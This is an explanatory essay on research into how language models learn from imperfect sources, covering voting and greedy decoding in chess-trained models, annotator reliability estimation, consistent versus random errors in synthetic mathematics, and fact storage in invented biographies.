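Sources can make the same mistakes without copying each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* points to common causes such as shared evidence, shared concepts and distracting conditions. Jurors who never speak to one another will still make the same mistake if they all hear the same convincing liar. AI models also share causes of error, including overlapping training data. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses correlations measured between open-weight models from different families. For models with 80% accuracy, the typical range of correlations would leave between 21% and 90% of a single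 model's error, however many models voted, so an error rate of 20% would fall to between 4% and 18%.

### Why a perfect imitator cannot beat its best source

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) connected voting to the way generative models produce output. They use "transcendence" to mean that a model scores higher on average than the best of the sources that produced its training data. (This is a different group from the one that trained image networks on random labels.)

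Their theory assumes unlimited data, a model that can fit any distribution, and sources that are all equally likely to answer any given question. Training then leads to frequency matching, so the model's probabilities are the average of its sources' probabilities. If the model samples from these probabilities, its expected score is the average of its sources' expected scores, which can't be higher than the best source's.

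A model that imitates several chess players can outperform each of them if it always chooses its most probable move (greedy decoding). Suppose that Ann and Ben reach the same position equally often, and that it has one good move. Each of them plays it 40% of the time. Otherwise, Ann makes a move that loses her queen, and Ben makes one that loses a rook. A model that imitates both gives the good move a probability of 40% and each blunder 30%. If it samples, it plays the good move 40% of the time, as they do. With greedy decoding, it always plays the good move, although each player's most frequent move is a blunder.

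Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote between the sources, but the vote adds up the probabilities the sources give each move instead of counting their favourites. If Ann and Ben each named only their favourite move, the good move would get no votes.

Lowering the temperature gradually moves the model from sampling towards greedy decoding. Sampling at temperature τ (tau) normally raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 0.1, the good move's probability rises from 40% to 90%. Zhang and colleagues prove that if greedy decoding beats the best source, so does sampling at any sufficiently low temperature.

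Greedy decoding can make a model more accurate than its sources in at least two cases. In the first, a single source sometimes picks an answer at random and is otherwise always right. Its errors amount to random label noise, which greedy decoding removes without a second source. In the second, each source is an expert on a different part of the questions and guesses on the rest. With ten such experts and 20 possible answers, the correct answer gets a probability of 14.5% and each wrong one 4.5%, so greedy decoding is always right.

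The same mechanism strengthens errors that sources share. If Ben also lost his queen 60% of the time, the model would give that blunder a probability of 60%. A low temperature would raise that probability and make the model worse than either player, and with greedy decoding it would lose the queen every time.

### Weak players, stronger models

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained language models with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess website. They filtered the full collection of about a billion games into three training sets, keeping only games of players rated at most 1000, 1300 or 1500, and named the resulting models ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each model learned to predict the next character in the plain text of a game, without being given a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

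The researchers rated each model over 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a chess program. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. At a temperature of 0.001, which is almost greedy decoding, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper elsewhere puts ChessFormer 1000 at about 1450. Under the usual rating formulas, a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score more than nine points in ten games. As the theory predicts, these two models surpassed their sources only at low temperatures. ChessFormer 1500 did not surpass its sources at any temperature.

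Weak players often play reasonable moves for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, a vote should help most in the positions where blunders are likely. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 100 games played by ChessFormer 1000, using Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by only 2.2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time instead of 23%.

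The comparison with voting fits chess less closely than it fits the theory. After about move 15, nearly every position is new, so no two players in the dataset have chosen a move in it. The model has to treat similar positions alike and combine the moves that different players made in them. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that it does, since positions with similar winning chances lie close together in its activations.

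The researchers attribute the failure of ChessFormer 1500 to a lack of diversity in its data. They measure diversity by the entropy of the moves played in a position, divided by the maximum possible for the number of legal moves. Entropy is high when players choose many different moves about equally often and low when nearly everyone plays the same one. Average entropy was highest in the data capped at a rating of 1000, lower at 1300 and lowest at 1500. On this account, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but the same relationship does not hold between players rated 1500 and 2000. Many stronger players would share the mistakes they still make.

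That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers could measure entropy only in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, which left out most of the middlegame. Entropy also measures how much players' moves differ, not whether their mistakes differ, so it would fall among stronger players simply because they agree on more good moves. The comparison also involves only three models. ChessFormer 1000 and 1300 reached about the same rating despite their different sources, which would also fit a limit on how well a network of this size can play without seeing the board.

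A small simulation in the same paper tests diversity more directly. Five simulated labellers sorted random inputs into ten classes, each using a distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best labeller when the labellers differed a lot and the temperature was low. In another experiment in the paper, language models with up to 7 billion parameters answered reading questions more accurately at low temperatures. That experiment did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text, so it supports only the claim about temperature.

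Zhang and colleagues stress that their models only remove errors. The experiment provides no evidence that a model can find a solution no human expert could have devised. Every move that wins the vote must have had substantial support among the players, at least in similar positions.

### How sources that are mostly wrong can be enough

When a question has many possible answers, a vote can succeed even if each source is usually wrong. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, demonstrated this with a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, connected by 54,500 facts. They took its structure from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the names with invented ones so a pretrained model could not already know the answers.

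They then created simulated experts, each with a private version of this world. In the first experiment, every expert had each fact right with the same probability. If an expert had a fact wrong, that expert's version replaced one of the fact's two entities with a random one of the same type, such as a different country. The researchers generated short paragraphs of plain sentences from the experts' versions and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on 10 million of these paragraphs.

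When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly with greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed near 20%, as the theory predicts for a model that matches frequencies.

For a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 experts give the correct answer. The other 80 spread their votes over all the wrong entities of the right type. With 401 candidates, each wrong answer would get 0.2 votes on average. When errors are spread evenly, a noise rate of 80% is tolerable if there are more than five possible answers.

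The number of experts matters because each one repeats its own mistakes. An expert who is wrong about a capital will give the same wrong answer in every paragraph on the subject, so more text from that expert adds no new votes. If no two experts gave the same wrong answer and ties were broken at random, a vote would be right 34% of the time with five such experts, 65% with ten, and 93% with twenty. Abreu and colleagues kept the total amount of text fixed as they added experts, so the improvement came from the variety of sources rather than more data. By contrast, the single noisy player in the chess theory makes new random mistakes each time, so a vote across that player's own games can correct them.

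### Learning from sources that write about what they know

Real people often share misconceptions about subjects they don't know well, and a simple vote among them would then give the wrong answer. Abreu and colleagues describe a second way for a model to outperform its sources, which they call skill selection. It requires sources to write more about the subjects they know. Most text about contract law comes from lawyers, for example, so a model that imitates the text on each subject mostly imitates people who understand it.

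For two sources, a and b, they derive a condition that must hold if a model that samples from its probabilities is to beat both:

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0.

Here r is a source's expected score on a question, g is the probability that text on that question comes from that source, and E is the average over the test questions. In words, the source that writes more about a question must also tend to answer it better. If both sources write equally often about every question, the left side is zero, and a perfect imitator again cannot beat its best source.

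Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 30% of medical ones, and a doctor has the opposite scores. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model that imitates the text scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, which is higher than either expert's score even without greedy decoding.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were as good at medicine as the doctor, the left side would still be positive, because the lawyer would be better at law and write more about it. But the model would score 84% on the same test, below the lawyer's 90%.

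To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and varied each expert's knowledge across them. One setting controlled how strongly experts kept to what they knew. At the maximum setting, the probability that an expert wrote down a fact equaled the expert's accuracy on that fact's cluster. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. The model's accuracy rose as experts kept more closely to what they knew.

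The researchers designed this experiment with shared misconceptions in mind, but it does not appear to have included any. They again chose each expert's errors at random, so the errors were scattered and greedy decoding could remove many of them. Selection and voting therefore both contributed to the result. Experiments with contradictory mathematical text test more directly what happens when sources make the same errors.

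### Combining facts from different sources

A model might also answer a question that none of its sources could. Suppose one expert knows who wrote a film, and another knows which award that writer received. Neither can name the award won by the film's writer, but a model that learned both facts might. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill generalization".

They tested it with the 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. Each expert knew one cluster of facts and made no mistakes. The model trained on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. It also trained on up to 80,000 two-step facts, each of which a single expert could have known, to learn how two-step questions work. The test questions combined facts from different experts.

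| Training and answering method | Accuracy on two-step questions across experts |
|---|---|
| Simple shortcuts based on how often entities appear together | 20% |
| Standard training with all 80,000 two-step examples | 34% |
| The same, with single facts also reworded in several ways | 37% |
| Naming the intermediate entity before answering | over 60% |

The model could reproduce almost all the single facts, so its errors came mainly from combining them. Rewording the two-step examples had no effect. Writing down the intermediate entity helped most because it split the task into two questions, each of which some expert could answer, and so turned the problem into one of selection.

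Abreu and colleagues suggest that a model will learn to combine facts when doing so is simpler than memorizing the combinations. Storing 80,000 two-step facts separately takes more entries than storing 54,500 single facts and one rule for chaining them, so the model should have preferred the rule unless the rule was very hard to learn. But the model's accuracy was 34%, so a preference for simplicity is probably not enough to make a model combine facts reliably without writing out the steps.

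### Estimating each annotator's reliability

All these methods treat sources as anonymous. If the training data record who gave each answer, a model can also learn which sources to trust. Dawid and Skene's classical method from 1979 estimates each annotator's error rates by comparing several annotators' labels for the same items, so it doesn't work if each item has only one label.

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate reliability while fine-tuning a language model, using only the annotators' identities. They assign each annotator i a number β_i (beta) between 0 and 1, and assume that the probability of a recorded label is

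β_i × (model's probability for the label) + (1 − β_i)/K,

where K is the number of possible answers. An annotator with β = 1 gives labels that follow the model's probabilities, and one with β = 0 guesses at random. Training adjusts the model and all the β values together to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

Suppose there are four possible answers and an annotator chooses one that the model gives a probability of only 5%. If the annotator has β = 0.9, this label affects the model 64% as strongly as it would in ordinary training. With β = 0.1, the figure is 2%, because under the formula the label is almost certainly a guess. Annotators who often contradict a pattern that fits the other labels get lower β values, so their later mistakes have less influence.

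One test used crowd workers' labels of whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. With one label per comment, REALM reached 92.4% accuracy and ordinary fine-tuning 84.7%. With all the labels, REALM reached 93.5%, compared with 91.6% for Dawid and Skene's method and 84.9% for majority voting. Ghiasvand and colleagues had selected the most and least reliable workers, so gains on a typical pool would probably be smaller. On a dataset of emotions labelled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM did not help.

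Experiments with simulated annotators show more clearly what knowing an annotator's identity adds. In the hardest setting, each question had one label. One annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10% of the time, so about 37% of the labels were correct. The table compares two sets of questions for the largest model (780 million parameters).

| | OpenBookQA (4 options) | PIQA (2 options) |
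|---|---|---|
| Share of the correct label | 37% | 37% |
| Share of each wrong label | 21% | 63% |
| Accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning | 61.4% | 26.3% |
| Accuracy with REALM | 69.7% | 76.5% |
| Accuracy with correct labels only | 71.6% | 77.8% |

With four options, the correct label is still the most common, and ordinary fine-tuning works fairly well. With two, the wrong label is more common, and ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to choose it. REALM still recovers the correct answers, which no vote-counting method could do.

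The labels alone can't explain this success. On two-option questions, the two poor annotators agree with each other on most answers, so a model that followed them would fit the labels better than one that followed the good annotator. Presumably the pretrained model was already accurate enough for its answers to match the good annotator's more closely from the start. The β values are also least dependable on two-option questions. REALM estimated the good annotator's reliability at only 0.28 on PIQA, compared with 0.81 to 0.99 on datasets with more options.

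*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same ambiguity in training simulated robots on demonstrations of mixed quality. The method learns to predict which demonstrator produced each action, and uses the differences between demonstrators to separate good actions from bad ones. It may mistake the good group for the bad one, so the researchers ask an expert to check a few actions, and they found that one check worked about as well as five.

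The method also needs demonstrators who differ in skill. When the share of good actions ranged from 10% to 90% across six demonstrators, it estimated these shares almost exactly. When all six were poor, with shares between 5% and 15%, it initially marked many bad actions as good. Further training on the robot's own attempts corrected most of these mistakes.

Both methods require a record of who produced each example. Web text rarely comes with one, so a language model would have to infer reliability from cues in the text.

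## Contradictory mathematical text: scattered errors and consistent errors

Abreu and colleagues gave their simulated experts random mistakes, which seldom agreed with each other. Krestnikov tested the effect of agreement using mathematical text, keeping half of the solutions wrong and changing only whether the errors agreed.

### Same noise rate, different errors

A program generated 5,000 problems of four kinds: multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appears twice in the training corpus, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one in the same format. Krestnikov trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, from scratch on this text, so they had no earlier knowledge of mathematics. Most of the models have between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters and read the text one character at a time.

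In one version of the corpus, the errors are random. The program changes a step of the solution to something plausible but wrong, and each mistake is different. In the other version, all the errors for a given kind of problem come from a single false rule. For example, a false rule for derivatives might always drop a certain term. Every wrong derivative then contains the same mistake, and a model can learn the false rule just as it learns the true one. Nothing in the text indicates who wrote a solution or whether it is right.

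### Why winning every comparison proves little

The usual test measures pair accuracy, the share of problems for which a model rates a correct solution as more probable than an incorrect one. In an earlier version of the paper, pair accuracy with random errors rose from 65% for the smallest model to 85% for the 86-million-parameter one. With a consistent false rule, it stayed between 44% and 51%. This looked like a preference for correct answers that grows with model size and disappears when the errors are consistent.

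The test is misleading when the errors are random, because the model divides the probability of a wrong answer among them. If half the training answers are correct and the rest are split evenly among five errors, a model that matches these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.1. Pair accuracy is then 100%, even though the five errors together are as probable as the correct answer. Higher pair accuracy in larger models may therefore mean only that they match the frequencies more precisely.

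The latest version of the paper replaces this test with a measure that adds up all the possible wrong answers:

share of the correct answer = p(correct) / [p(correct) + p(wrong₁) + p(wrong₂) + …].

In the example, this is 0.5/(0.5 + 5 × 0.1), or 50%. That is the neutral value whenever each problem has one correct and one wrong solution in the corpus. The measure requires a list of every possible error, which is available here because a program generates them.

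With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model had a pair accuracy of 87.4%, and the share of the correct answer was 59.0%. That share is higher than the correct answer's frequency, but the odds are only about 1.4 to 1. With a consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, or 49.3% when the correct and wrong solutions were matched in length, so the model did not favor the correct answer.

With a single false rule, correct and false solutions did not always win equally often. In an earlier experiment with the 3.5-million-parameter model, the correct solution won only 35% of comparisons on derivatives, compared with 51% on the other kinds of problem. Krestnikov suggests that the false rules can be simpler as text, since dropping a term leaves less to write. This may be why the false solutions won more often on derivatives even though both kinds were equally frequent in the training data.

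### Several false rules

The difference between the two measures matters most for the result that was once the paper's most striking. Krestnikov trained the smallest model on corpora with several false rules for each kind of problem, choosing at random which one to apply. Going from one false rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47% to 78%. The table compares the measured values with the probabilities that frequency matching would produce.

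| Number of false rules | Correct answer, if the model matches frequencies | Each wrong answer | Measured pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 46.6% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 77.6% |
| 3 | 50% | 17% | 82.8% |
| 5 | 50% | 10% | 84.8% |
| 10 | 50% | 5% | 88.3% |

With one false rule, the two answers are equally probable, so pair accuracy should be near 50%. With two, the correct answer is twice as probable as either wrong one, so it should score higher in nearly every comparison, apart from noise in the model's estimates. A model with no preference for truth would therefore show the same jump in accuracy.

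Another set of runs varied the number of wrong solutions to each problem, which also changes the neutral value of the share.

| Random errors per problem | Neutral share of the correct answer | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20% | 36.1% |

The correct answer got a higher probability than its frequency each time, and its lead over the neutral value grew from 6 to 16 percentage points. A model that samples from its probabilities would still be wrong most of the time with two or four errors per problem. But if four errors split the remaining 64% evenly, each would get 16%, less than half of the correct answer's 36%.

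It isn't clear where the extra share comes from. The models may get better at applying the correct rule than at imitating random mistakes, and so assign some probability to errors the program never makes. Another possible explanation comes from an exploratory run, in which a model trained only on wrong solutions still preferred correct ones in 54% to 60% of pairs. Krestnikov suggests that correct solutions may be more regular as text, with simpler numbers and more consistent signs. The correct steps in the wrong solutions may also contribute, since a solution with one random mistake is mostly correct.

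### When the false rule is more common

In the experiments so far, the correct and wrong solutions were equally frequent, or the wrong ones were divided among several errors. In another experiment with the smallest model, Krestnikov made a single false rule more common than the correct one. Here each problem appeared only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution.

| Share of correct solutions in the corpus | Pairs won by the correct solution: random errors | Pairs won by the correct solution: one false rule |
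|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 47% |
| 40% | 79% | 28% |
| 30% | 75% | 15% |
| 20% | 69% | 10% |

When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. At 80%, it preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. Pair accuracy is a fair test here because each correct answer has only one wrong alternative. But it measures how often the model prefers the false answer, not how strongly, so a model whose probabilities matched a 60/40 split exactly would choose the false answer every time.

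With random errors, the correct solution won 67% of paired comparisons even when only 10% of solutions were correct. The variety of errors can explain this result without any resistance to falsehood. If the incorrect 90% is spread evenly over more than nine different errors, each error is rarer than the correct answer.

### Compression as an explanation

Earlier versions of the paper explained these results by compression. A model that assigns a text the probability p can be used to store it in about −log₂ p bits, so less predictable text takes more space. As *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains, minimizing a language model's loss is therefore equivalent to minimizing the length of the compressed corpus. A classical principle, minimum description length, adds the space needed to describe the model itself. The best explanation of the data is the one for which

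length of the model + length of the data, given the model

is smallest.

A model needs some space to store a correct rule, but hardly any more to store the answers that follow from it. The same is true of a consistent false rule. Random errors follow no such rule, so each has to be stored separately. If every problem had 100 equally plausible mistakes, recording which one occurred would take about 6.6 bits per problem, or some 33,000 bits for 5,000 problems. On this account, a model should favor correct answers when the false ones take many bits to store, but there is no reason to expect this when they take few.

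Two papers give independent evidence that something like this trade-off affects learning. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) predicts that a network will rely on a simple shortcut until it has enough data to make a more complex feature worth its extra description length. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor. *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) found that how well a language model compresses its training data predicts its performance on many benchmarks. Neither paper tests whether compression favours true answers over false ones.

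The argument also has a gap, because the random errors are part of the corpus and a model must encode them whichever answers it favors. The shortest code uses one bit to record whether a solution is correct and, if it is wrong, another 6.6 bits to record which mistake it contains. Raising the probability of the correct answer above 50% lengthens the code for wrong solutions without shortening the total. With enough data, compression therefore leads back to frequency matching. However, a model that gives correct answers a share of 59% needs only about 0.02 bits more per solution than one that gives them 50%, so training does little to remove a mild bias that has some other cause.

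### Errors the model can learn to predict

Adding false rules increases the number of bits needed to compress wrong solutions and also splits the probability over more wrong answers. When the rule is chosen at random for each wrong solution, a compressor needs one bit to record the choice between two rules and 3.3 bits for ten. Krestnikov attributed the jump in pair accuracy with a second false rule to these extra bits, but splitting the probability also produces a jump by itself.

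In later experiments, the problem indicated which false rule would apply, which made the errors predictable. The correct answer's share then fell below 50%. The tests included models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, trained only on synthetic mathematics, so the result is not limited to very small networks.

The compression account doesn't predict this. Several false rules, together with instructions for when to use each, should take at least as much space to describe as one correct rule of similar complexity, so the correct answer should keep an advantage or at worst tie. Frequency matching doesn't explain it either, because it predicts exactly 50%. Whatever the reason, a model can give a wrong answer more probability than the answer's frequency would suggest when that answer follows from the problem in a learnable way.

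Krestnikov has since withdrawn the claim that a model's preference tracks how compressible the errors are. Another piece of evidence for it was weak from the start. An earlier version of the paper used gzip, a standard compression program, to measure how much harder the wrong solutions were to compress than the correct ones. Across nine experiments, a larger gap tended to go with higher pair accuracy (rank correlation 0.68). But the experiment with the largest gap had a pair accuracy of only 58%, while one with a gap about a quarter as large had 78%. In the series that used more and more false rules, the gap grew along with the number of wrong answers splitting their half of the probability, so the correlation couldn't show which of the two was responsible for the higher accuracy.

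Compression is therefore a plausible motivation for the experiments, but not an established explanation of their results. The finding that a single consistent error removes the preference for truth holds whether or not compression explains it.

### Why splitting helps the model's output

Splitting probability among several wrong answers distorts a measurement of the model's preference, but it also makes the model's output more accurate. Greedy decoding chooses a correct answer with 50% probability over five wrong ones with 10% each. The same kind of vote lets a chess model outplay the people it imitates.

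Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write solutions to 500 problems with greedy decoding and checked the results by computer. Models trained with random errors solved 52.8%, while models trained with a consistent false rule solved 35.6%. Both were trained on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, so the 17-point difference comes from the kind of error. For the smallest models, the difference was about 10 points.

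Accuracy varied a lot by type of problem. With random errors, the largest models got 80% of derivatives, 70% of factoring problems and 61% of equations right, but none of the multi-step arithmetic. Networks of this size often fail to carry digits correctly over several steps. The models could still rate a correct arithmetic solution above a wrong one when shown both, so some of the failures reflect a lack of skill rather than a preference for wrong answers. The consistent rule reduced accuracy most in factoring, from 70% to 38%.

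### Correct answers inside networks that memorized errors

Researchers can also look for the correct answer inside the network. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on 40,000 additions of two four-digit numbers, 5% of which had random wrong answers. They made every digit of each wrong answer incorrect, so the network could not get any part of it by adding correctly.

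About 4,000 steps into training, the network gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabeled additions, although their correct sums were not in its training data. After step 5,000 it started to memorize the wrong answers. By the end it reproduced them almost perfectly and still added new numbers correctly.

On the mislabeled additions, the network first worked towards the correct answer and then replaced it with the memorized one. Du and colleagues found this by applying the network's final output step to its intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens, and looking at the first digit of the answer. The second layer gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10%. One layer later, the figures were close to 0% and 100%.

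Memorization even depended on this computation. In a second task, the network learned to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" from training data that again contained some wrong answers. When the researchers removed information about the mentor from the activations, the network also became much worse at recalling the memorized wrong answers, even though recalling them doesn't require knowing who the mentor is.

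The noise rate was low, and Du and colleagues expect generalization to collapse as it rises. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, tested noise rates up to 80%. They used sums that wrap around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12, and trained a two-layer network on half of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At the highest noise rate, only about 1,280 training examples were correct. Each pair appeared only once, so the network could not rely on the most common answer for a pair and had to combine evidence from different pairs.

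A network can solve this task by representing numbers as waves, because both waves and the sums repeat. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron's weights. The errors the original network had memorized badly corrupted its answers, but the filtered network was almost always right on new sums. The discarded part of the weights still reproduced many of the wrong labels.

This recovery relied on knowing what the correct solution looks like. A more general method, which divided the neurons into a group for the rule and a group for the errors, helped less because the same neurons contributed to both. The addition network learned the rule first, whereas Liu and Lu's networks fitted wrong labels slightly earlier than correct ones. Liu and Lu attribute this to training on all examples at every step, which can give wrong labels more influence early on.

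Both experiments used random errors. If half the labels instead followed a consistent false rule, the network could learn both the correct rule and the false one. Researchers who found both rules in the network would still need outside information to tell which was correct.

### From exercises to ordinary text

With synthetic mathematics, researchers can change one property of the errors while keeping everything else fixed. A false rule applied consistently, and as often as the correct one, is a counterexample to the idea that predicting text automatically leads a model to the truth. These experiments cannot show how often large models learn falsehoods in practice, because web pages contain clues about their authors, real errors agree only partly with one another, and true and false claims are rarely equally common. Most of the models tested were also thousands of times smaller than leading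 language models, and none had been trained further on human feedback.

Krestnikov tried the comparison on 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. In half of the training text, a program replaced names and other details, either at random or consistently. In the consistent version, every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". At 86 million parameters, the original paragraph won 71% of comparisons against random replacements and 46% against consistent ones. The 71% has the same flaw as in mathematics, because probability is split among the random replacements. The 46% is easier to interpret. The consistently altered encyclopedia describes a world with much the same structure under different names, so the text alone gives a model little basis for assigning the real version a higher probability.

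Another test used simple sentences about an invented world of animals, plants, minerals and potions. With one false conclusion, the correct one won 47% of comparisons. With two it won 40%, and with 16 it still won only 60%. Frequency matching predicts that the correct conclusion will win clearly once there are two false ones, so the mathematical results may not fully apply to prose. These were exploratory runs with the smallest model.

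A larger experiment mixed contradictory mathematics into ordinary web text, with mathematics making up 8% of the corpus. Pair accuracy was 77% when the errors were random and 47% when they followed a consistent rule. The latest version of the paper presents its web-text results as descriptive only, because they rest on pair accuracy rather than the share measure. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) comes closer to practice by continuing to pretrain an existing language model on conflicting biographies of invented people and on real facts that change over time or are disputed.

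False beliefs about the real world also tend to conflict with other facts. A wrong rule for solving equations can look fine until someone puts the solution back into the equation. In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov added such checks to the training text. The check always gave zero for correct solutions, but for the false rule it left a remainder that varied from problem to problem. With the checks, the smallest model preferred the correct solution in 71% of pairs, compared with 44% on the same tasks without them.

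This suggests that connections between facts can expose a consistent error, but the result may be partly another effect of splitting. A model that cannot calculate the remainder spreads its probability over many numbers, so it gives any particular wrong solution a low probability. Pair accuracy fell to 61% at 86 million parameters, which is consistent with larger models learning to predict the remainders. However, that figure comes from only two training runs, and the larger models may have needed longer training.

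## Invented biographies: how repetition, wording and junk text affect stored facts

A network that has learned to add can correctly answer a sum even if its training data contain the wrong answer, but no such rule exists for birth dates. If the only page about a person gives the wrong date, correct dates for a million other people will not reveal the mistake. Only further statements about the same person can, as in the fictional world of Abreu and colleagues, where the experts in effect voted on each fact separately. What a model learns about a fact therefore depends on how often the fact appears in the training data, how it is worded, and what other text the data contain.

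The effects of repetition, wording and junk text are hard to measure on the web. When a chatbot gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, it may have learned it from a biography or from a quiz page with the same question, and nobody can count every page that mentions it. Researchers therefore invent people, using a program that picks each person's birth date, university and employer at random and writes them up in sentences. As *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) explains, no fact in such a dataset follows from another, so a model cannot infer an answer it has not stored. Researchers also control how often each fact appears, how its wording varies and whether anything contradicts it.

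### One wording or several

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people with six attributes each: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Each biography states these attributes in six sentences. The researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people. They then tested it on the same kinds of questions about the other half, whose biographies were also in the pretraining data.

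With one biography per person, the model memorized the text almost perfectly and learned the answers to the fine-tuning questions, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. More training did not help. A model with 682 million parameters failed in the same way even after going through the biographies 1,350 times. Rewriting the biographies improved accuracy, as the table shows.

| Training text | Test questions answered correctly |
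|---|---|
| One biography per person | 9.7% |
| Five biographies in different words, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words and different orders | 96.6% |
| One biography per person, mixed from the start with questions about half of the people | 86.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. They fed biographies into the trained model and tried to predict each attribute from the model's activations at different points in the text. When the model had trained on one biography per person, a probe predicted the employer barely better than chance until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. When the model had trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe was almost always right as soon as the model had read the person's name.

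The model trained on a single version had therefore linked the employer to everything that came before it. If a person's biography always gives the same birth date, a birthplace of Princeton and communications studies at MIT before naming Meta as the employer, the model can predict "Meta" from those details without connecting it to the person's name. A question contains only the name, so the model can't retrieve the answer. The results for birth dates, which always came straight after the name, support this explanation. The model got 33% of them right, far more than for the other attributes. When the order changes between versions, the name is the only clue that always comes first.

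Mixing in questions from the start also worked, but the model first learned the answers from the questions themselves and only later connected them with the biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies of only some people, accuracy rose for the others too.

All the facts in this experiment were arbitrary, so the benefit of rewording cannot depend on whether a claim is true. If one author states a false claim in five different ways, a model should be able to use it as easily as a well-paraphrased true one.

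Models that have already learned a language may need less variety. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) gave pretrained models invented facts in a bare form: a name, a meaningless symbol that stood for a relation such as "mother", and a second name. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters memorized 100 facts for each of five relations and could then retrieve 36% of them from ordinary prompts. After the researchers fine-tuned it once on half of the facts, all phrased in the same way, its accuracy rose to 76% on the facts it had seen only in the bare form. Seven other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, also improved substantially.

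More repetition in the first stage made the second stage work better. For facts about authors, three memorization passes led to 35% accuracy on new phrasings, and 20 led to 98%. This is compatible with the biography results, though they seem to show the opposite. In the bare form, only the name and the symbol come before the answer, so the model has to link the answer to the name. Shuffling the biographies has the same effect.

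Wording also affects how well a model retains facts during later training. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 20 invented facts, one after another. Most of the facts, such as a metal that melts when it gets cold, contradicted common knowledge. One version of the training repeated a single sentence per fact in two formats. The other used 24 examples per fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences. After training on the last fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts when trained on repeated sentences and 46% when trained on varied examples.

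How well the model recalled a fact depended on the wording of the facts that came after it. When O'Neill and colleagues followed a fact with ten others in repeated sentences, accuracy on the first fact was 8% to 9%, however they had phrased it. When the ten later facts came with varied examples, accuracy was 44% to 48%. Repetitive training apparently damages what a model learned before, and varying a fact's own wording does not clearly protect it.

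### Measuring stored facts in bits

The number of facts a model can store is also limited. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this limit in bits in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The invented birth dates have 200 × 12 × 28 = 67,200 equally likely values, so each contains log₂ 67,200 bits, or about 16. With the birth city, university, major, employer and a pronoun, each biography contains 47.6 bits. The place of work adds no bits because the employer determines it.

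A model may know some of this and not the rest. Leaving names aside, the number of bits it has stored about a person is

stored bits = 47.6 − remaining loss on the facts, in bits.

A model that gives every correct value a probability of 1 has zero loss, so it has stored all 47.6 bits. A model that has learned only the day and month of birth has stored log₂ 336, or 8.4 bits. The calculation includes only the loss on words that carry facts, since predicting "was born on" requires no knowledge of the person. Allen-Zhu and Li then add the information in the names and divide the total by the number of parameters.

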